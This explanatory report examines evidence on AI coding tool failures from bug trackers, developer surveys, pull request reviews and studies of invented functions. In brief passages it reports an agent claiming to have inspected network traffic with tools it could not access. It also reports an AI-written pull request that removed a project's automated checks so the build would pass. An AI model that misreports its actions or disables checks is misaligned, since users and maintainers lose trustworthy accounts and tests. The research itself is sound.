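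People can also disagree about a bug's root cause. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular response and the surrounding software handles it badly. The researchers searched the bug trackers of Codex, Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. Of 3,037 bug reports that had attracted enough discussion or a proposed fix, 255 (8.4%) were of this kind. The shares were similar for Codex (82 of 963, or 8.5%) and Gemini CLI (90 of 1,201, or 7.5%). The study did not include Claude Code.

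In one of these reports, the model behind Gemini CLI wrote a commit message with backticks around some words. The message was fine, but Gemini CLI passed it to the command line, which treats anything between backticks as a command to run, so those words vanished from the message. Labellers might disagree about whether to blame the model for using backticks or the tool for not handling them.

Users and developers disagree about such cases too. One user complained that Codex had overwritten their changes to a file, and suggested that it check for changes before editing. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In 168 of the 255 reports, users either blamed the software around the model or wrote a fix for it. Developers merged a fix to the software in 62 cases, blamed the model in 39, and in most of the others took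 part without settling where the fix belonged.

Zhang and colleagues worked from the text of the reports and did not reproduce the bugs. Their figure of 10% for model behaviour therefore depends partly on how users and developers explained each problem, and another team could reasonably get a higher or lower one.

The most common symptom in the reports that Chen and colleagues read was a silent error, where the agent seemed to work normally but the result was wrong. This was the symptom in 108 of the 255 reports, including 56 of the 82 about Codex. In one case, the agent said it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic. It had no access to those tools, and the log contained no record of the steps.

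### Copilot in 2023

Tracker reports from when AI coding tools mainly completed lines of code show a similar pattern. In June 2023, Zhou, Liang and colleagues collected reports about GitHub Copilot for *Exploring the Problems, their Causes and Solutions of AI Pair Programming* (2023). They gathered 473 GitHub issues, 706 GitHub discussions and 142 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. If several users had the same problem, the team recorded it once.

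Of the 1,355 problems, 57.5% were about operating Copilot, such as failures to start, log the user in or show suggestions. Another 15.6% were about compatibility with editors, plug-ins and keyboards. Only 59 problems (4.4%) were about the content of Copilot's code suggestions. Zhou and colleagues found that these included 25 low-quality suggestions, 12 nonsensical ones, 8 with bugs and 2 that were insecure. In one of the buggy suggestions, Copilot wrote `setState(!state)`, which flips a setting, when the user needed `setState(true)`, which always turns it on.

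Zhou and colleagues suggest that users may be less inclined to report bad suggestions than trouble with the tool.

The paper first appeared in 2023 as *On the Concerns of Developers When Using GitHub Copilot*, and its numbers changed between versions.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues | 476 | 473 |
| GitHub discussions | 706 | 706 |
| Stack Overflow posts | 184 | 142 |
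| Largest category | "Usage Issue", 56.9% | "Operation Issue", 57.5% |
| Compatibility | 15.3% | 15.6% |
| Feature requests | 15.3% | 14.9% |
| Content of suggestions | 4.9% | 4.4% |

The new name for the largest category makes little difference, but anyone comparing two summaries of the study could mistake "usage" and "operation" for separate findings. The more interesting change is that the later version left out unanswered Stack Overflow questions, which the first version included. The total number of problems fell by only about 3%, but problems with the content of suggestions fell by about 14%, from roughly 69 to 59, though some of that drop may be due to relabelling.

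The rest may have come from the new requirement for an answer. In the first version, the team found confirmed solutions for about 35% of all problems, but only five for the roughly 69 problems with suggestions. A user who can't log in often gets an answer that works, such as signing out and back in. Bad suggestions rarely have such a fix, so a study that keeps only answered questions tends to lose complaints about code. Both versions also limited the GitHub material to closed issues and answered discussions, which may have kept the 4.4% low from the start. Zhang and colleagues' restriction to closed issues could have had the same effect.

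### What trackers are good for

Bug reports are most useful for finding defects in a tool, especially ones that appear only in unusual conditions. Anthropic described one such bug in Claude Code, which it fixed in April 2026. The faulty change had passed human and automated review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. It caused problems only in stale sessions, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Many users will encounter such conditions sooner than a test suite does, and a report with exact steps to reproduce the bug can save engineers much of that time.

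Bug trackers are a poor guide to how often agents write bad code. The 0.6% for invented features is a share of the closed, deduplicated bug reports that Zhang and colleagues sorted by root cause, so it doesn't show that only 0.6% of AI coding failures are hallucinations. Their list of symptoms also includes 45 reports in which the tool made up results or claimed to have done something it had not. Many people would call those hallucinations too, though a few may already be counted among the 22 reports of invented features.

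The choice of denominator matters even more. Chen and colleagues found 11 reports in which the model used a tool or tool setting that did not exist. That is 4.3% of the 255 bugs they analysed in detail, 0.4% of the 3,037 reports they read and 0.03% of the 32,373 issues they started with, but none of these percentages measures how often the error occurs per task.

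## What developers say in surveys

Ticking a box in a survey takes much less work than writing a useful bug report, so surveys reach many developers who would never report a failure anywhere else. But surveys count people, not failures. If 66% of developers tick the box for a problem, that means they have had it at least once. The figure doesn't show how often they had it, or how common it was compared with other failures.

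A problem that most developers have encountered can still be rare. Suppose 5% of all failures with AI assistants involve invented packages, and these are spread at random among 100 developers who have each had 21 failures. Each developer has a 34% chance (0.95²¹) of having encountered no invented packages, so about 66 of the 100 will have encountered at least one. In general, if a type of failure makes up a share *s* of all failures, the proportion of developers who have encountered it after *n* failures each is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

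| Failures per developer | Have met a type that is 5% of failures | Have met a type that is 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 97% |
| 21 | 66% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Once developers have had 100 failures each, a survey would find that nearly the same share of them had met each type, although one type is ten times as common as the other. In practice, failures of one type probably cluster in certain projects, so fewer developers would meet each type than the formula predicts.

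### Stack Overflow's questions

Stack Overflow (2026) runs the best-known survey of programmers. The latest one drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, and the company published the results on October 6, 2026. Fewer than half of the respondents (14,304) answered a question about how much they "trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" as part of their workflow.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
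| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure / I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The answers overlap. A developer who uses AI only for low-risk tasks and checks the results fits both the first and third answers but could choose only one.

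Two other results relate to trust. Of 13,945 respondents, 52.1% said it was very important for an AI tool to cite its sources, 26.5% said it was important and 14.0% somewhat important. Of 14,428 respondents, 62% viewed using AI at work favourably.

None of these results shows what went wrong when developers used AI. Stack Overflow (2025) had asked about that a year earlier with the question "which of the following problems or frustrations have you encountered?" The 31,476 respondents could select every answer that applied.

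| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite | 66% |
| Debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming | 45.2% |
| I don't use AI tools regularly | 23.5% |
| I've become less confident in my own problem-solving | 20% |
| It's hard to understand how or why the code works | 16.3% |
| Other | 11.6% |
| I haven't encountered any problems | 4% |

The company apparently did not repeat this question in 2026. It is missing from the AI results in the survey's overview, and Antipov (2026) mentions nothing like it in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*, a Russian account of the AI results. The closest item in that account is about deliberately avoiding AI, for which nearly 59% of respondents gave reasons. The most common, at 17.1%, was the fear of losing skills or training one's own replacement.

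The 66% is a share of everyone who answered, including people who seldom use AI. If the 23.5% who don't use it regularly chose no other option, then 86% of regular users had run into "almost right" solutions and 59% had found debugging more time-consuming.

"Almost right" also covers several types of failure. It could describe the earlier `is_local` function, which missed the computer's own network name, or a program with one invented function or one unsafe database query. The list had no separate answers for invented functions, insecure code or ignored instructions, so a reader can't match the 66% to any type in the catalogues.

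Insecure code wasn't on the list, but it might have scored highly if it had been. In the same survey, Stack Overflow asked when people would still want another person's help if AI could do most coding tasks. Of 29,163 respondents, 61.7% said they would when they had ethical or security concerns about code. The question was about an imagined future, so the answers don't show how many respondents had encountered insecure code.

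Worrying about a failure is also different from having experienced it. In 2025, 87% of 28,930 respondents agreed that they were concerned about the accuracy of AI agents' information, and 81% about the security and privacy of data. But only 31% of those who answered a separate question used agents at work, so roughly two-thirds of the people who gave an opinion on agents' accuracy can't have been using agents themselves. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a company that sells coding tools, also covers developers' concerns about code quality, reliability and security.

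### How wording changes the results

The share of respondents using AI tools rose by about four and a half points, from 78.5% in 2025 to 83% who used at least one in 2026. The headline figure for 2025 was 84%, but it included people who only planned to use AI tools, so comparing it with the 2026 figure hides the increase.

Even that rise is uncertain, because the question changed. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow used to ask, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" In 2026 it asked about using AI at work, and people marked the types of tools they used on a list. Seeing chat tools on the list may remind people to count a chatbot they use only occasionally. But someone who uses AI only for a hobby project could have said yes to the old question and not to the new one. Stack Overflow also stopped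 asking whether people were developers by profession, so the 2026 figures for professionals cover people who create code as a primary part of their job.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use of agents rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in a smaller survey in April 2026. Both surveys asked the same question, so the wording can't explain the increase, but the smaller survey may have reached different people.

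Small changes to the answer options matter too. The share with a favourable attitude towards AI rose only slightly, from 59.7% in 2025 to 62.0% in 2026, but the share answering "very favorable" rose from 22.9% to 31.6%. The next option down changed from "favorable" in 2025 to "somewhat favorable" in 2026. Someone who liked the tools might have chosen "favorable" in 2025 and "very favorable" in 2026 because "somewhat favorable" seemed too weak.

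Readers can also blame too much of a shift in survey results on a change in wording. Trust in AI's accuracy fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) notes that a neutral answer, new in 2025, redistributed some responses. But ADMIN Magazine's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2025) reports that distrust rose from 31% to 46% over the same period. Based on these figures, the share of respondents who expressed neither trust nor distrust fell from about 26% to about 22%. A new neutral answer should have made that group larger, so it doesn't account for the growth in distrust.

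### How the figures get garbled

In Stack Overflow's survey, 66% of developers reported solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% reported time-consuming debugging. Some outlets mistakenly gave 45% as the figure for the first problem. The two are easy to confuse because Stack Overflow's summary puts both percentages in one sentence and says the first problem often leads to the second. ADMIN Magazine did not confuse them.

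The Decoder also changed the meaning, reporting that most developers spend more time fixing AI-generated code than they expected. The figure was 45%, which becomes a majority only after excluding non-regular users, and the survey answer doesn't mention expectations. It describes debugging AI-generated code as "more time-consuming" without saying than what.

Stack Overflow's own summaries contain similar slips. The 2025 results page states that the share of professional developers who believe AI struggles with complex tasks dropped from 35% to 29%. In the table below that sentence, 41.4% of professionals rate AI bad or very poor at complex tasks, and 29.1% rate it good or very good. The 29% seems to be the share with the opposite opinion.

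The 2026 overview describes trust as rising to more than 87% "from 31% last year". The 87% combines four answers, including trusting AI only for low-risk tasks. In 2025, respondents rated their trust in the *accuracy* of AI's output, and 33% chose "highly trust" or "somewhat trust". A developer who uses AI for small jobs and checks everything could have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and been counted in the 87% in 2026 without changing their mind. The 31% matches the share who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024, though that may be a coincidence.

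According to the same overview, 80% of respondents use AI for at least an hour a day. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the figures for hours of use are for people who use AI daily. Antipov puts that group at 10,926 people, about a third of all participants.

### Asking about specific failures

Latif, Raihan and colleagues asked more specific questions in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026). They surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, and watched 14 developers build an application with their own AI tools.

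Of those surveyed, 99.1% had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, and 78.5% had done so more than once or twice. When asked to select every type of failure they had encountered, 75.9% selected outdated answers given with confidence, and 70.7% selected code that was syntactically correct but logically wrong.

The 99.1% and the 70.7% seem inconsistent. A subtle bug in code that a developer has accepted is usually a logic error, so nearly all of the 116 should have ticked the second box too. Some of the bugs may have been other kinds, such as security weaknesses. People also skip boxes in a long list, while a direct question about one event prompts them to try to remember it.

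A comparison with Stack Overflow's 2025 survey shows an even larger gap. Latif and colleagues found that 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them in a way they did not understand at the time. Only 16.3% of Stack Overflow's respondents ticked "It's hard to understand how or why the code works". Both the respondents and the questions differ. A developer could agree with the first statement after a single puzzling solution, whereas the second sounds like a regular difficulty.

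Neither survey gives the share of failures that belong to each type. Tambon and colleagues got somewhat closer by collecting frequency scores, from "never" to "always", from 34 people. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), participants instead ranked seven concerns from most to least concerning. Ranking separates problems that everyone would have ticked, but someone with one serious concern and six trivial ones can give the same ranking as someone worried about all seven.

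Researchers can also mistake one survey's categories for another's. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) says that both its own respondents and Stack Overflow's saw hallucinations as the biggest challenge with agents. But Stack Overflow's item was about the accuracy of information, and many inaccuracies are not hallucinations. The German researchers did avoid comparing the percentages directly, because the questions and the selection of respondents differed.

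### Who answers, and what they remember

People choose whether to take Stack Overflow's survey, and the company promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Of 14,304 respondents, 48% said they trust AI when they can verify it. A random sample of that size would give this figure a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but that calculation doesn't apply to volunteers.

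Suppose developers who have had a problem are twice as likely to answer a survey as those who haven't. If 49% of all developers have had it, 66% of the respondents will report it.

Recruitment could bias the results in either direction. Antipov reports that 64% of respondents visit Stack Overflow less often for simple answers. Developers who are happiest with AI may have stopped visiting altogether, which would make them less likely to see the survey. By contrast, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) recruited people through AI-related projects on GitHub to reach enthusiasts. Latif and colleagues recruited through professional networks and public Facebook groups, and included only people who regularly use an AI coding assistant.

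Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells its archive of programmers' answers to AI companies as verified knowledge that can improve "AI performance and trust". The conclusion that developers want AI to cite trustworthy sources suits that business. This is a reason to check the answer tables before relying on the company's summary of them, though not a reason to doubt the counts.

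Memory also biases the answers. A developer will remember an agent deleting unsaved work, but probably not the tenth wrong import that week. Asking whether something has *ever* happened also mixes old tools with new ones. Half of the people in the Bangladeshi survey had used AI assistants for more than a year, so some of their bugs may have come from models they no longer use. DORA's *Survey Questions*, from a research programme on software delivery, limits several questions about AI to the last three months. A fixed period makes events easier to recall and stops the figures from rising just because people have used AI for longer.

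### What only developers can report

Despite these problems, surveys provide information that the other records lack. A commit shows that someone fixed a bug, but not that finding it took all day. The 45% who found debugging more time-consuming reported extra time that even a complete list of faults would not measure. Surveys and interviews can also capture work that never reached a repository, such as the abandoned AI solutions that people described to Tufano and colleagues.

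Developers can also describe how they check AI-written code, which affects how likely they are to report a failure and therefore every other count. In Latif and colleagues' survey, 25.0% of respondents said they read every line thoroughly before running the code, 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it immediately. The most common check, used by 73.3%, was to run the code and look at the output. Unit tests were used by 26.7%, and 20.7% had a colleague review the code.

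People who said they read AI-written code more carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs (a correlation of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1). Careful reading probably catches bugs, but people who like to think of themselves as careful may also be reluctant to admit mistakes. On the other hand, careless readers may never discover some of the bugs they accepted, which would make the true relationship stronger than the reported one.

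## Failures found when AI-written changes are reviewed

Code review is another check on AI-written code, and in open-source projects it is usually public. A developer or coding agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. The project's maintainers read it, ask for corrections, and either merge it into the project or close it.

Pull requests have some advantages over complaints and bug reports for counting failures. Researchers can also count the pull requests that went well, so they can calculate failure rates as well as each type's share of all failures. Reviewers are supposed to look for faults, including ones the author would have missed. Because people open pull requests too, researchers can compare AI-written code with human-written code.

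### Why maintainers turn down agents' changes

Much of this research uses AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 of them, from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Maintainers had merged 71.5%. The team sampled 600 rejected pull requests to find the main reason for each rejection, but 38 were no longer on GitHub, leaving 562.

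*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only the 8,106 bug fixes in the same collection. Maintainers had merged 65.0% of these, 26.1% had been closed without merging, and 8.9% were still open. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 326 closed fixes, agreeing with a kappa of 0.82.

The table puts the two sets of reasons side by side, with some of the smaller categories combined.

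| Main reason | All changes (of 562) | Bug fixes (of 326) |
|---|---|---|
| No human review, or closed for inactivity | 228 (40.6%) | 45 (13.8%) |
| Duplicate, or another pull request solved the problem | 142 (25.3%) | 72 (22.1%) |
| Failed tests, build or deployment | 99 (17.6%) | 76 (23.3%) |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 (6.0%) | 50 (15.3%) |
| Unwanted, low-priority or obsolete change | 24 (4.3%) | 26 (8.0%) |
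| Review started but never finished | not listed | 18 (5.5%) |
| Maintainers refused the fix after revisions | not listed | 16 (4.9%) |
| Closed without explanation | not listed | 13 (4.0%) |
| Other | 35 (6.2%) | 10 (3.1%) |

Ehsani and colleagues' published percentages are slightly lower (38% for the first row, for example) because they divide by 600.

Faulty code was the reason for 24% of the rejections in the first study and 39% in the second. In the first study, 66% of the rejected pull requests were duplicates or never got a proper review. In the second, 53% were closed because the problem had been solved elsewhere or no longer mattered, because the review stalled or never started, or for no stated reason.

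The two studies differ most on pull requests that nobody reviewed. Without the 228 unreviewed pull requests in Ehsani and colleagues' sample, faulty code would account for 40% of the rejections, close to Alam and colleagues' figure. Different labelling rules may explain part of the difference. If a pull request fails its tests and nobody comments on it, one team could reasonably record a test failure and another a lack of review.

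An unexplained rejection may still be due to bad code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, counted such cases separately. They first removed pull requests that had no human comments, then examined 353 rejections. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7%, and another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as being duplicates or test submissions. The other 33.1% had no visible reason, so the share of agent failures could be anywhere from 36% to 69%. All three teams used AIDev, so their similar figures are weaker evidence than they would be if they came from three separate collections.

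Maintainers closed 26.1% of all bug fixes, and 38.7% of the closed fixes had technical faults, so maintainers turned down roughly 10 in every 100 fixes for a technical fault. Of those 10, about five failed tests and four had incorrect or incomplete code.

The share of pull requests that nobody reviews also depends on how busy the maintainers are. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that open pull requests at Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. If maintainers respond by closing more pull requests unread, faulty code will be the reason for a smaller share of rejections even if the code is no better.

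### What a merge shows

A pull request may be merged with little inspection. Peralta and colleagues found no visible feedback or corrections from a reviewer in 79.1% of the merged pull requests they examined. In another 15.4%, a reviewer gave feedback that the agent acted on or changed the code directly. Many of these changes concerned missing tests, settings for automatic checks, or a project's own conventions.

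Reviewers helped with 29 of 49 merged Copilot pull requests but only 1 of 167 from Codex. Codex also had the highest merge rate in Ehsani and colleagues' data, at 82.6%, compared with 43.0% for Copilot. Codex may have written better code, but its users may also have been more willing to merge without a review. Merge rates also varied by type of work, with maintainers merging 84% of documentation changes and 55% of performance improvements.

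Maintainers also merge changes with known kinds of fault. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) covers changes meant to tidy up code without altering what it does. Maintainers merged 73.5% of them, including many that set off new warnings from an automatic code checker, though often they also cleared old ones. Some of the new warnings may have been too trivial to hold up a merge.

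### What maintainers see that tests miss

Tests check what a program does, but maintainers also ask whether the change was needed, whether it fits the project, and whether the next person will be able to work with it.

For *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, the company behind Devin, asked maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write coding tasks and specify what would make them refuse a solution. One task was to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently handled longer warnings in the following way, shown here with simplified text:

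```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only with older software.\n";
```

The first line uses the new function, but the second writes directly to the program's error output. Both lines appear correctly on the screen, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to save warnings in a file, only the first line of this warning will be saved. The solution therefore breaks the maintainer's rules.

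FrontierCode also checks for changes to unrelated files. It runs the agent's new tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there doesn't show that the change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports this problem in most of the merged performance fixes it examines. The tests merged with those fixes also pass on the unfixed code, so they don't show whether the program got faster.

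FrontierCode applies rules that maintainers wrote in advance, and a language model judges some of them. Cognition also has a commercial interest in coding benchmarks. Maintainers' own refusals are less systematic. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labelled or renamed as "slop" or similar, meaning low-value AI output. It found 1,786 in 76 projects, up to July 2026. The table shows the most common reasons maintainers gave and a few related to testing. A pull request could have several reasons.

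| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's rules on AI | 141 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Change had no value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account with many submissions | 82 |
| Duplicate | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
| Fix did not solve the problem | 64 |
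| Solved a problem that never occurs, or added an undiscussed feature | 46 |
| Build failed | 42 |

Build failures and incorrect fixes, which good tests might catch, come up in at most 6% of the pull requests. Tests can't detect that a change is pointless or that the problem it solves never occurs in practice. In one case, the change removed the project's automatic checks so that the build would pass. Lamb similarly reports seeing a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom instead of the cause.

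Raskin and colleagues included only pull requests that maintainers already considered slop, and two projects supplied 42% of them, so these counts don't describe AI-written changes in general. The same two projects account for 339 of the 439 cases without a reason. "Looked AI-generated" is a judgement about where the code came from and may sometimes have been wrong.

Maintainers' complaints may also become outdated quickly. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He writes that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year. This is one maintainer's impression of one project, but most of the AIDev pull requests are older than the improvement he describes.

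### CodeRabbit's comparison with human code

None of these rejection studies shows whether code written by people would have done better. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 320 AI-assisted pull requests with 150 that it treated as written by people alone. The AI-assisted group had 1,083 issues per 100 pull requests, about 1.7 times the human group's 645.

| Type of issue | AI rate divided by human rate |
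|---|---|
| All issues | 1.7 |
| Critical and major issues | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Logic and correctness | 1.75 |
| Security | 1.5 to 2 |
| Readability | more than 3 |
| Formatting | 2.66 |
| Missing error handling | nearly 2 |
| Excessive reading and writing of data (performance) | about 8 |

The security range comes from Knowles (2025), *Study finds AI-generated code far buggier than human work*, and from Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, which CodeRabbit sponsored. CodeRabbit's own summary gives "up to 2.74×" for security issues, which is probably the figure for the worst type of weakness rather than for security as a whole. The sponsored article also reverses one of CodeRabbit's results. It reports that AI-written changes include error checks almost twice as often as human ones, but CodeRabbit found that these checks were *missing* nearly twice as often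 in AI-written changes.

The performance ratio is especially uncertain because CodeRabbit found few performance issues. One case in 150 human pull requests and 17 in 320 AI ones would produce a ratio of 8. One more case among the human pull requests would cut it to 4.

CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool, and its report ends by recommending one, so it is worth examining the method closely. Several parts of the method could have affected the result.

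According to Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts*, automated tooling, presumably CodeRabbit's own, reviewed the pull requests. An issue is therefore anything the software flagged, even if a maintainer might have dismissed it. False alarms could make the reported ratio of 1.7 too low or too high. If each pull request in both groups had three false alarms, the ratio for real issues would be 7.83 to 3.45, or about 2.3. But if the tool raised more false alarms over the style typical of AI-written code, the true ratio would be lower than 1.7.

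**Hidden AI use.** CodeRabbit looked for signs of AI use, such as commit messages and files left by AI tools, and assumed that pull requests without them were human, though it acknowledges that some may not have been. Only 13.9% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied disclosed AI use at the start, but careless contributors may be less likely than others to disclose it. If a fifth of CodeRabbit's human group was AI-assisted and had as many issues as the AI group, the remaining human pull requests would average about 5.4 issues each, and the ratio of AI to human issues would rise to 2.0. The correction would be smaller if the hidden AI code was better than the labelled code, perhaps because developers had rewritten it.

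CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues per pull request in AI changes as in human ones. Longer changes have more room for mistakes, so if the AI changes were 68% longer on average, length alone could explain the difference. However, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites research that found agents' pull requests to be smaller than people's. If that was also true of CodeRabbit's sample, the ratio per line would be higher than 1.7.

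Knowles reports that CodeRabbit used Poisson rate ratios, a common way to compare counts of events. The simplest version treats every issue as independent. With about 3,470 issues in one group and 970 in the other, it gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 1.8 for the ratio. But issues cluster, and CodeRabbit found that pull requests with very many issues were much more common in the AI group. If the standard deviation of issues per pull request were as large as the average in each group, the interval would widen to about 1.4 to 2.0. That is still above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the interval doesn't account for hidden AI use, differences in pull request size, or a biased reviewer.

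Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing merged changes within the same projects. They found that agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a confirmed follow-up fix (3.68% needed one, against 2.34% of human changes). This figure is close to 1.7 partly by coincidence, since the two studies measured different things. But both found more problems in AI-written changes, so it is reasonable to conclude that AI-assisted code from 2025 had somewhat more faults than human code.

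### More faults or different faults

AI-written code could have more faults than human code, a different mix of faults, or both. The next table uses invented numbers of faults per 100 pull requests.

| Type of fault | People | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 20 (40%) | 40 (40%) | 10 (20%) |
| Readability | 20 (40%) | 40 (40%) | 35 (70%) |
| Security | 10 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
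| Total | 50 | 100 | 50 |

Assistant A makes twice as many mistakes as people do, in the same proportions. Assistant B makes as many mistakes as people do overall, but half as many in logic and security and far more in readability. Someone who saw only the percentages would think that A was just like a human programmer and that B was the one to worry about.

CodeRabbit's results for logic errors are close to Assistant A's. The sponsored article gives 194 logic and correctness issues per 100 AI pull requests. That is 1.75 times the human rate, which works out to about 111 per 100 pull requests. Logic errors still made up almost the same share of all issues in both groups, at 18% for AI and 17% for humans.

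In CodeRabbit's data, AI-assisted changes had more of nearly every type of fault, but a type's share of the total grows only if its ratio is higher than the overall ratio of 1.7. Readability's share would have grown by about 80% or more, because its ratio is over 3. Security's share would have changed little, because its ratio is between 1.5 and 2.

The evidence on how common each type of problem is relative to the others is weaker than the evidence on the total number of problems, because it depends on what the reviewer looks for. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) sorted 18,000 code reviews into six themes and found that AI reviewers raised the concerns people value most too rarely and lower-priority concerns too often. An automated reviewer like CodeRabbit's may therefore make readability look like a larger part of the problem than a human reviewer would.

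Human reviewers' comments alone can't show how often each kind of fault occurs either. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026), 38.5% of comments on agents' pull requests concerned correctness, logic or features, 10.3% concerned style and 2.9% concerned security. But according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31% of reviewers' comments on human-written code were about understanding it, compared with 17% on agent-written code. Other kinds of comments could therefore make up a larger share on agent-written code even if it had the same faults.

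## How often assistants invent functions and packages

Software can check automatically whether a function or package exists, so researchers have looked for invented packages in hundreds of thousands of answers, far more than anyone could label by hand. Published figures still range from under 1% to almost 50%, partly because studies count different things as inventions and divide by different totals.

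### What counts as an invention

Four kinds of failure are easy to confuse, because all of them involve a library or function that doesn't work as the code expects.

| Failure | Example | Invention? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent function or attribute | A call to `find_path_to_glob` in a project without that function | Yes |
| Non-existent package | An instruction to install a library that nobody has published | Yes |
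| Real function or setting from the wrong version | A setting that the library's developers have since removed | No |
| Real function used wrongly | `selectRelevantChunks()` where the program needs `selectChunks()` | No |

Tufano and colleagues chart four kinds of error separately: 68 non-existing functions or attributes, 36 wrong choices of function, 32 wrong parameters and 11 wrong or incompatible library versions. The first kind equals about 8% of the 868 genuine items, and all 147 labels equal about 17%, so a study that pools the four kinds gets a much larger figure.

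Some errors are hard to classify as inventions. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) describes a chart setting called `use_line_collection` as imaginary, but older versions of the plotting library Matplotlib accepted it. In an example from *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a model called Python's real `timedelta` function with a `year` parameter that doesn't exist. The paper classifies this as an "API knowledge conflict", a type that makes up 20.4% of the hallucinations in the study. (An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs.) Calls to functions missing from the project count as "dependency conflicts", which make up 11.3%. Neither percentage measures inventions alone, because the first type also includes outdated functions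 and missing safety checks, and the second also includes undefined variables.

The word "hallucination" often covers still more. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it for code that directly contradicts the request, the surrounding code or known facts. For example, one task defines a number sequence whose item 1 is 3. A program that sets this item to 1 counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the task. If the program sets the item correctly but then tries to read another item it hasn't calculated yet, the error counts as a mistake in reasoning instead.

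Five models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, produced 1,212 hallucinations in 3,120 answers. About 40% of the hallucinations contradicted the request, 26% conflicted with facts about a library or project, and 17% used an undefined variable. Most invented functions would fall in the 26%, but so would most real functions used wrongly. Overall, 36% of the answers contained at least one hallucination, and at most about 10% can have contained one that conflicted with facts about a library or project.

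### How software detects inventions

The simplest test for invented functions and packages is to compile or run the code, though running a Python program checks only the lines it reaches. The test can also produce false alarms, because a real package that isn't installed causes the same error as an invented one.

A type checker reads the whole program without running it and compares the names in it with the definitions in the installed libraries. To do this, it has to work out what kind of object each variable holds. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) separates "invented members", methods that don't exist at all, from "misplaced members", real methods called on the wrong kind of object. A checker that only searched a library for the method's name would miss misplaced members.

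Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two Python type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, on six models' answers to three sets of tasks. They counted four Python errors as "imaginary features": missing modules, failed imports, missing attributes and wrong data types. The checkers flagged between 14% and 85% of these, depending on the model and tasks. After reading 600 cases, the team judged that even an ideal checker could catch only 48.5% to 77%. In one set of tasks, Mypy and Pyright together flagged 19% of the sampled cases, but only 4% for the right reason.

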